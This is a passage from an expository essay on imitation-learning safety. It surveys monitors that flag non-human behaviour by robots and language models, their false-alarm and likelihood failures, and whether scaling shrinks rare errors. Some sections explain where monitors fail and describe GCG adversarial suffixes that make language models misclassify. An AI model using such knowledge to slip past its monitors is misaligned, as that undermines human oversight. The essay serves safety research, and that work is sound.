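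Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with better guarantees for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. As the run gets longer, the rate at which the algorithm asks for help approaches zero, and so does the total risk of catastrophe it adds beyond the mentor's. Most results in learning theory guarantee only that the average loss per step approaches zero, which can still allow many catastrophes. The algorithm doesn't need a prior over models, but it must be given a class that contains the mentor's policy, so it doesn't remove the realizability problem. Its assumption about similar situations could also fail in driving, where two scenes may look almost identical except that a child is stepping off the curb in one of them.

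*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, which inspired the conservative imitator's minimum rule, describes a Bayesian reinforcement learner that plans for the worst case among its plausible models of the world. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a different way to make such a learner cautious. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its models allow for a large negative reward that it has never seen. Once it has consistently received high rewards, it has much to lose from trying an unfamiliar scheme.

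## Can a monitor tell when an imitator has left human behavior?

The conservative imitator requests help because its designers built caution into the way it chooses actions. Most imitators have no such mechanism, so developers who want a warning have to add a *monitor*, a separate program that watches the imitator and raises an alarm. A monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data (*out-of-distribution detection*) or for outputs unlike anything a person would do in that situation.

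Detecting strange inputs and detecting strange outputs are different tasks, because a strange input needn't lead to a strange output. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) taught a two-armed robot to clean up spills with white and gray towels, then gave it a green one. The robot usually failed, but it sometimes cleaned up the spill anyway, as a person would have. Strange outputs can also follow ordinary inputs. When Anthropic's faulty servers put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's answers to ordinary English questions, a monitor that checked only inputs would have missed the error.

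### The model's own likelihood

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that training a model of the inputs and flagging improbable ones can fail badly as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its loss was 3.46 bits per color value on new CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 2.39 bits on the house numbers. Each picture contains 3,072 color values, so a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times as probable under the model as a typical new CIFAR-10 picture.

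Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other types of image model also gave higher probability to the unfamiliar pictures.

The explanation is that the house-number pictures have about the same average colors as CIFAR-10 but vary less around that average. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned this perfectly. The curve is highest at 0. If new pictures have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9, their numbers lie closer to the peak, and their average log probability is higher by

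½ × (1 − 0.9²) × 3,072 ≈ 292 nats

The most probable picture is a uniform gray, which the model would almost never generate, like the run of 100 heads from the biased coin. Nalisnick and colleagues found that pictures of a single color did get the highest probability, and that making any picture grayer raised its probability. Their derivation is approximate, but for a simplified version of Glow it predicts the error regardless of the model's parameters.

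A monitor could also flag inputs that are too probable. That would work in the bell-curve example, but the monitor would still miss any unfamiliar input whose probability fell in the normal range.

The probability an imitator assigns to its own output is no more reliable. A language model stuck in a loop assigns its text higher probability as the text becomes less like human writing. *SAFE* (2025), a study of monitors for robots that follow written instructions, tested four measures based on the probabilities of the robot's output tokens. On tasks new to the monitor, a failed run scored as more suspicious than a successful one only 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

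### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several imitators on the same data, each with different random starting parameters, and raise an alarm when they disagree. The models should learn much the same thing where recordings are plentiful, but their answers depend more on their starting parameters where there are none. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) tested this with ten networks that learned to balance a pendulum. The networks agreed mainly in situations close to the recorded ones, so disagreement was a good sign that a situation was unfamiliar.

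But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained five copies of Glow from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, the house numbers still had a higher average likelihood than the training pictures. They didn't measure disagreement directly, but comparing models won't reveal an error they all make. The image classifiers CORnet-S and ResNet-50, for example, made nearly the same errors.

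Disagreement between models can also cause false alarms. If some operators turn a mug with the left arm and others with the right, one model may learn to use the left and another the right. The models then disagree sharply, although both copy people well. Menda and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator mostly has one way of acting in each situation.

### Classifiers that look for differences

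Developers could also train a classifier to distinguish human behavior from the imitator's. Such a classifier tests directly for non-human output, but it learns only the differences that appear in its examples. If an imitator does something non-human once in a million actions, a recording of 100,000 actions has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Xu and colleagues raise a similar concern that classifiers trained on recorded robot failures may not recognize new kinds of failure.

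A classifier may also learn a difference unrelated to behavior. In one simulator used in *SAFE*, a run ended as soon as the robot succeeded, but a failed run continued until time ran out. A monitor could have identified every failure by counting the elapsed time. *SAFE* prevented this by comparing all runs of a task at the same length. Someone training a classifier on human and machine recordings would have to rule out many such differences, including those in cameras, lighting and recording speed.

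### Imitators that hand over to a person

Researchers have used these signals for years to decide when an imitator should give up control. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced *SafeDAgger*, which adds a "safety policy" to DAgger, a second network that predicts whether the imitator's action would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a set amount. If so, the demonstrator takes over. In a car-racing simulator, SafeDAgger required far fewer queries than DAgger and led to better driving.

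The demonstrator in that experiment was a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's state, so the experiment didn't test how well a person would take over. The safety policy also compared only steering angles, so it would have had no basis for flagging an imitator that steered correctly but failed to brake for an obstacle.

*EnsembleDAgger* lets the imitator act only if its action is close to the demonstrator's and its networks agree. The method treats agreement as a sign that a situation is familiar, and assumes that familiar situations are safe because demonstrators usually avoid danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the demonstrator often has to pass close to danger to finish the task. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses the method as its baseline.

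Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, give the example of moving a fork close to someone's mouth, where the situation may be familiar but a small error matters. Their system therefore estimates two quantities:

- *Novelty* is the disagreement among several imitators.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current situation, with later success counting for less.

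The person says how often they are willing to be interrupted, and the system sets its thresholds to match. With a target of 1% of steps, it handed control to the person because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. With a person available to help, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts. Without the novelty signal it succeeded in 12, and without the risk signal in 18. Both signals seem useful, though the difference between 18 and 20 successes is too small to show much on its own.

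### Failure detectors for robots

Recent monitors are mostly built to detect when a robot is about to fail its task or has already failed. Task failure isn't quite the same as non-human behavior, since people also drop things and a robot can succeed with movements no person would make. But these monitors provide the best available figures on how well such warnings work.

Xu and colleagues' system, *FAIL-Detect*, learns only from successful runs. At each step, it scores how much the current situation or planned action differs from those runs, and it raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Their best scoring method uses a model that converts camera and joint data into what should look like random noise, and unusually large noise values raise the score. This method may still have the likelihood problem. In the simplified version of Glow, only the noise term varied between pictures,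 and the model still assigned higher probability to house numbers than to the training pictures.

Most of these systems set the threshold by *conformal prediction*. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a simple version:

1. Run the robot until there are 19 successful runs for calibration.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Set the threshold at the highest of these 19 scores.

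If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of the 20, so the chance of a false alarm during that run is at most 5%. This calculation doesn't estimate how many failures the monitor will catch.

The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment can break it. When *SAFE* applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, false alarms exceeded the intended rate on three of five benchmarks.

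FAIL-Detect's average *balanced accuracy* was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that cause no alarm, so random guessing gives 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever scoring method did best in each setting.

False alarms were a particular problem on real robots in new conditions. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most methods did worse when the robot had to fold a crumpled towel or a green one, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but developers would need such runs for every new environment. Xu and colleagues note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. That is a fair point if the aim is to detect non-human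 behavior, since a person would probably fold the towel more smoothly.

*SAFE* instead learns from both successes and failures. It uses the robot policy's internal activity to predict whether the run will fail, including on tasks that weren't in its training data. The table shows how often each method rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one on new simulated tasks. The first two rows cover fewer policies because those methods didn't work with all of them.

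| Signal | Failed run scored as more suspicious |
|---|---|
| Probability of the policy's own output tokens, best measure | 62% |
| Mismatch between one plan and the next | 65% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions, best measure | 71% |
| FAIL-Detect's best scoring method, adapted to use failures too | 71% |
| Similarity to internal activity in past failures and successes, best measure | 74% |
| SAFE, better version | 78% |

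On a real robot, no method scored above 64% on new tasks. The researchers suspect that the failures were too varied to share a recognizable pattern.

Warning times are harder to compare. Xu and colleagues measured time from the start of a run, and their best method usually raised an alarm before an average successful run would have finished. This doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure. In one of their examples, the alarm came when a part slipped from the gripper, too late to prevent the drop. For *SAFE*, people marked when each failure happened or when someone should have stepped in. In simulation, the monitor could often detect failures early in a run, potentially before they happened.

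Raising alarms early on average doesn't show that a monitor works, either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor that immediately flags every run has an excellent detection time but is useless. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore uses the time the failure began to check whether the alarm is right at each moment.

The time a monitor takes to compute can also use up the warning time. A monitor called STAC compares 256 sampled plans at each step with those from the step before. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own method took 0.04 seconds or less.

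### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even a much better monitor would perform poorly on very rare events. Suppose an imitator makes one dangerous departure from human behavior in every 100,000 actions, and a monitor catches 99% of these departures but wrongly flags 1% of all other actions. The monitor would then raise about 1,000 false alarms for every departure it caught.

| | Number in 100,000 actions | Alarms |
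|---|---|---|
| Dangerous departures | 1 | 0.99 |
| Other actions | 99,999 | 1,000 |

There are about 1,000 false alarms for each true one, so about 0.1% of alarms are real. Catching all the dangerous departures instead of 99% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. To guarantee that rate for single actions, the conformal method would need at least 99,999 harmless actions for calibration, all collected under the same conditions in which the monitor is used.

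Tests of robot monitors hide this problem because many of the test runs fail. Suppose a monitor detects 76% of failures and wrongly flags 24% of successful runs, which matches FAIL-Detect's average in simulation. If half of all runs fail, 76% of its alarms are correct, but if one run in 100 fails, only about 3% of its alarms are correct.

Requiring a second monitor to agree can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, there are only about 10 false alarms for each true one, and the pair still catches 98% of dangerous departures. But monitors trained on the same data probably share many errors. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires the score to stay above the threshold for three consecutive frames before raising an alarm. This filters out brief spikes but delays the alarm, and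 a score that is wrong in one frame is likely to be wrong in the next.

The original monitor is still useful as a filter. It reduces the number of actions someone has to check from 100,000 to about 1,000 while missing only 1% of the dangerous ones. Whether a person can check that many depends on how often alarms arrive and how long each takes to check. If the imitator acts once per second, there is a false alarm about every 100 seconds and a real one about every 28 hours. At 30 seconds per alarm, the person spends more than eight hours checking false alarms for each real one. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, so it would be hard to stay attentive.

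Hoque and colleagues studied a much easier version of this job. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots threading rings over pegs. Under three of the four methods, the robots decided when to ask for help, and the participants played a card-matching game between requests. Under the fourth, the participants watched the robots continuously and decided when to step in. The table shows averages per session.

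| Method | Times the person took over | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person watches continuously | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer interventions) | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The method that interrupted people most also produced the worst results on both tasks. Having people watch continuously didn't solve the problem, perhaps because it is hard to follow three robots at once. But these robots often needed help and each session lasted only 350 steps, so the study doesn't show how someone would respond to a real alarm after a thousand false ones.

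Developers can avoid relying on a person's immediate judgment by having the machine stop automatically. If each stop lasts ten seconds, the monitor in the example stops the machine for a total of just under three hours for each dangerous action it catches. That may be worthwhile for a robot arm that can safely hold still, but it is much less so for a car on a highway, where an unnecessary stop can cause a crash.

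## Does scaling up shrink non-human errors or move them?

An imitator that almost never did anything non-human would hardly need a monitor. Developers have mostly improved imitators by *scaling*, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling lowers the average loss quite predictably, but the average can fall without errors in rare situations becoming less frequent.

### What a falling loss promises

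Researchers describe the effect of scaling with *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to the losses of models of different sizes. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from the fit. If α is 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the term A/N^α. For an imitator, E estimates the entropy of human behavior, and the other two terms together estimate KL(human, imitator).

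The smaller the KL divergence, the less often a model can make non-human errors. If scaling kept reducing the divergence toward zero in every situation, these errors would eventually disappear.

But a scaling law describes only the average. Suppose 99.9% of situations are ordinary and 0.1% are rare, and a larger model improves only on the ordinary ones:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
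| KL in ordinary situations | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| KL in rare situations | 1 | 1 |
| Average KL | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| Share of the average from rare situations | 1% | 9% |

The average falls by a factor of nine, which would look like excellent progress even though nothing has changed in the rare situations. In those, the imitator can still do something non-human up to 63% of the time.

### Situations the data never covered

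An imitator has the least evidence of what people would do in situations that never appeared in its training data. How quickly more data reduces the share of such situations depends on how often rare situations occur. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common situation is proportional to 1/i^1.5, so the fourth most common is an eighth as frequent as the most common.

1. After m recorded examples, situations with a frequency well above 1/m have almost certainly appeared, and those well below it almost certainly haven't.
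2. The frequency falls to 1/m at a rank proportional to m^(2/3).
3. All the situations beyond rank r together have a share proportional to 1/√r. Substituting m^(2/3) for r gives a share proportional to 1/m^(1/3).

Ten times as much data reduces the unseen share by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. In a fuller calculation, the share is about 0.94/m^(1/3), where m is the amount of data.

| Recorded examples | Share of situations never seen | Number in a million decisions |
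|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.94% | 9,400 |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 4,400 |
| 1 billion | 0.094% | 940 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0094% | 94 |

Ten times the data would cut the share by a factor of 3.2 if the exponent were 2, but only by a factor of 1.2 if it were 1.1. Cao and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.5 for code and close to 1 for ordinary text, so more data would reduce the share less for text than for code.

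Use of an imitator can also grow faster than its training data. If developers collect ten times as many examples but the imitator makes a hundred times as many decisions, it meets about 46 times as many unseen situations as before.

An unseen situation needn't lead to an error, though. A driver who has never seen a purple truck still knows to brake for one, and a good model may also handle a new situation by relying on similar cases. The calculation treats every situation as separate, so it bounds what the imitator has seen but not how well it generalizes.

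Simple events that have never happened before also run out slowly. As an earlier section explained, an optimizer with a KL limit can exploit such an event, and more recordings help only by using these events up. Proposition 2 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* concerns the simplest event that hasn't happened yet but will, where an event's complexity is the length of the shortest program that recognizes it. As time passes, the complexity of this simplest event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps is only about 5 after a trillion steps, and in the long run the complexity grows even more slowly.

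A step counter shows why. A very short program can recognize when the counter reaches 10^100, even though that is extremely far away. The largest number a program can print grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so whatever step the imitator has reached, it takes very little extra length to name a much larger number.

The safe KL limit for an optimizer can therefore rise only extremely slowly as the data grow. But the step counter also shows a weakness of the result, since the next simple event might come long after people have stopped using the imitator. The paper's practical evidence is that self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This evidence is more worrying than the proposition because those conditions come up in ordinary use.

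### Are image models' mistakes becoming more human?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that the error consistency between people and image networks was little better than chance. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison with 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Some models had trained on about a million pictures and others on as many as 940 million. Ninety people classified 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches and noisy photographs, in 85,120 trials, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

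The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. Whether their remaining errors were more human-like depended on the pictures:

- On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture), more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On sketches, some models trained on very large datasets agreed more closely with people than with standard networks.
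- On the other twelve, which included rotated pictures and pictures with altered contrast or added noise, more accurate models didn't make more human-like errors.

So scaling made errors rarer on many kinds of picture but made them more human-like on only some.

Another common measure is *shape bias*. Researchers show a model pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the share that match the shape. People mostly go by shape, while standard image networks rely more on texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that its model, the largest of its kind at the time, was closer to people on this measure than existing models. Training on pictures and text together also raises shape bias, though *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024)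 reports that such models still don't reach human levels.

A more human-like shape bias doesn't guarantee more human-like errors. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), further training on altered pictures raised a standard network's shape bias but made its errors less consistent with people's. The pictures used to test shape bias can also mislead. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture contains outlines of the object it came from, so a model that answers "elephant" to an elephant texture may be responding to the elephant's shape.

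More recent tests still find a gap. *LAION-C* (2025), which used distorted pictures designed to test models trained on web-scale data, found error consistencies with people between 0.15 and 0.45. Networks in the largest experiment from 2020 scored only 0.07 to 0.08, but on different pictures, so the difference doesn't directly measure progress.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalyzed the human data from 2021 after sorting the distortions by how hard they made the task for people. Models that combine vision and language were the most consistently human-like. Among models trained only on pictures, vision transformers made less human-like errors under mild distortions than convolutional networks, an older design, even though they were typically more accurate on undistorted pictures. Under severe distortions the order reversed. With heavy blur or noise,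 the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. No model came close to the agreement between two people. (The models included CLIP and BLIP, which are several years older than the study.)

Xu and colleagues also measured how often a model and a person choose the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong, which error consistency ignores. Under mild distortions, several models agreed with people in this way almost as often as two people agree with each other. This is encouraging because it suggests many of these wrong answers are ones a person might give, even if the model gives them on different pictures.

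Tests of newer kinds of model support the same conclusion. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared descriptions of scenes by people and by models. In multimodal large language models, which handle both pictures and text, the only type of error that remained significant was that they sometimes relied on parts of the picture that people didn't use. Of the error types in the study, this one had the least effect on how closely a model's description resembled a human one. A model can therefore describe a scene much as a person would while relying on different parts of the picture.

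*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that, on six tests of reading charts and graphs, every model's pattern of errors matched people's far less closely than people's patterns matched each other. GPT-4V came closest, but a model with only 0.3 billion parameters wasn't necessarily far behind.

### Robustness and its ceiling

Removing one kind of error can create another. The 2021 study included five adversarially trained networks. The stronger this training was, the more easily random distortions misled the network. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 50%. The same training also raised shape bias, making the networks more human-like on that measure.

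In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how much scaling could improve adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10, where networks classify almost all ordinary pictures correctly, and let the attacker change each color value by up to 8 levels out of 255. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted scaling laws to the results. They then used these laws to choose the size of a new network and its dataset. This network classified 73.71% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with about 71% for the previous best.

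The fitted curve levels off at about 90%, however much computing power developers use. Even reaching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time.

To interpret the 90% ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, almost the same as the ceiling. Some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The researchers judged 727 pictures invalid for this reason, using the three people's answers and GPT-4. In 39% of these, the network and at least two of the three people made the same mistake.

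Those shared mistakes aren't non-human errors, but people could still recognize the other 1,902 pictures (19% of the full test set), and most of the network's errors on those are probably non-human. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scored 79.49% and people scored about 96.46%.

The match between the two ceilings is suggestive but not strong evidence. The network's ceiling comes from extending a curve well beyond the best network, and the human ceiling comes from three people who knew the project. The attacks were aimed at this network, so the human score doesn't show how people would do against attacks designed to fool them. A more robust network might also force attackers to make changes that fool people more often, which would lower the human ceiling.

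### Larger language models under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied strings of text that mean nothing to people but make a model fail. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models on tasks such as recognizing spam and deciding whether a film review was positive. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then used an attack called GCG to search for ten tokens to add to each text, and counted how often the added tokens made a model misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly.

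On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, larger models didn't seem any harder to attack. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

Accuracy on unmodified emails would not have revealed these differences, because the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of spam examples correctly and the largest at least 99%. A person would presumably ignore ten meaningless tokens at the end of an email, so most of the successful attacks probably caused non-human errors.

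Larger models benefited more from each example in adversarial training, but they needed more computing power to reach the same robustness. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker benefited more at every model size tested, though this advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing power than defending it, but none of the tested models had reached that point.

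### Random and systematic errors

Scaling could also change whether errors share a cause, which matters because independent errors rarely combine into a catastrophe. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something related by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a systematic error, or *bias*. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error is partly *variance*. They write

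error = bias² + variance

and call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This held even among a model's answers to the same question. When they split the answers to each question into longer and shorter ones, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer ones were noticeably more incoherent.

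Model size had a less consistent effect. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As models grew, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

In a small experiment that bears more directly on imitation, the same paper's researchers trained transformers to copy a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Imitation loss fell as a power law with model size. When the models acted on their own predictions, larger ones had much less bias but only somewhat less variance. As size increased, the models learned where the program was heading faster than they learned to follow its path reliably.

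Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This would support the view that imitation errors rarely reinforce one another. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise without systematic errors becoming harmless. If scaling reduced bias² from 60 to 6 and variance from 40 to 10, incoherence would rise from 40% to 63%, although both kinds of error had fallen. Incoherence is also an average, so it would hardly reflect a rare, dangerous goal in the remaining bias.

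The measure also compares a model's answers with the correct ones, not with people's. A misconception that most people share counts as bias, though a model that repeats it is imitating people well. People can also have high variance, since someone may guess differently each time. To measure non-human errors this way, researchers would have to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's.

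Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged the answer probabilities from several of o4-mini's attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as a robot dropping a plate.

### Size, data or reinforcement learning?

New commercial models often have more parameters, more data and more reinforcement learning than the ones they replace. Comparing an old model with a new one therefore can't show which change affected its errors. Some of these studies can partly separate the causes:

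| Study | What the researchers varied | What the comparison can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues (2021) | Data, network design and training objective | Data from network design, in part |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Size, amount of data and quality of data | The effect of each on robustness |
| Howe and colleagues, Pythia | Size, then adversarial training | Size, with the same original training text |
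| Hägele and colleagues, Qwen3 | Size | Size, among models that already had reasoning training |
| Hägele and colleagues, copied program | Size | Size, in pure imitation |

The image studies suggest that data matter more than model size or design. Geirhos and colleagues found that larger datasets improved accuracy on unusual pictures more than better designs did. On the five sets where errors became more human-like, standard networks trained on 940 million pictures came close to CLIP, the best model. But a large dataset wasn't enough by itself. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, was more accurate than people overall, yet its errors didn't match theirs well. It had learned partly from labels produced by another model, while CLIP learned from text on the web. To test whether CLIP's advantage came from better labels, the researchers used CLIP to relabel a standard dataset and trained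 an ordinary network on it, but this didn't make the network more robust.

One proposed explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same *shortcuts*, meaning cues that work in the training data but not elsewhere. As evidence, two copies of the same network trained on very different data overlapped less in which pictures they got wrong than two different networks trained on the same data. If that explanation is right, a larger network may learn the same shortcuts more thoroughly.

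The quality of the data also affects the best performance a model can reach. In one of Bartoldson and colleagues' fits, the lowest possible loss was 0.56 with artificial pictures from one of the better generators and 0.48 with perfect ones. Making the model larger or adding more pictures of the same quality would not close that gap.

The Pythia results are the clearest evidence about size in language models because every Pythia model learned from the same text. Size alone didn't reliably make them more robust. But among Qwen2.5 models that had gone through safety training, larger ones were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. That is plausible, but they didn't test the same models on this task without the safety training.

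None of these studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing a base model with the agent built from it. Duan and colleagues' results on loops come closest, since Qwen3-8B repeated whole sentences more often after reasoning training that left its size unchanged. None of the language-model studies in the table covers the leading models of 2026. The newest models that Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025, and the newest that Howe and colleagues tested are older.

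Reinforcement learning could also leave an error that scaling can't remove. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what the training rewards and what the developers want. Larger models may shrink the first gap, along with the variance, but there is no reason to expect them to shrink the second. If the reward is wrong, a more capable model will pursue the wrong thing more accurately. A pure imitator is trained to match human behavior, so its second gap depends mostly on whose behavior the developers recorded.
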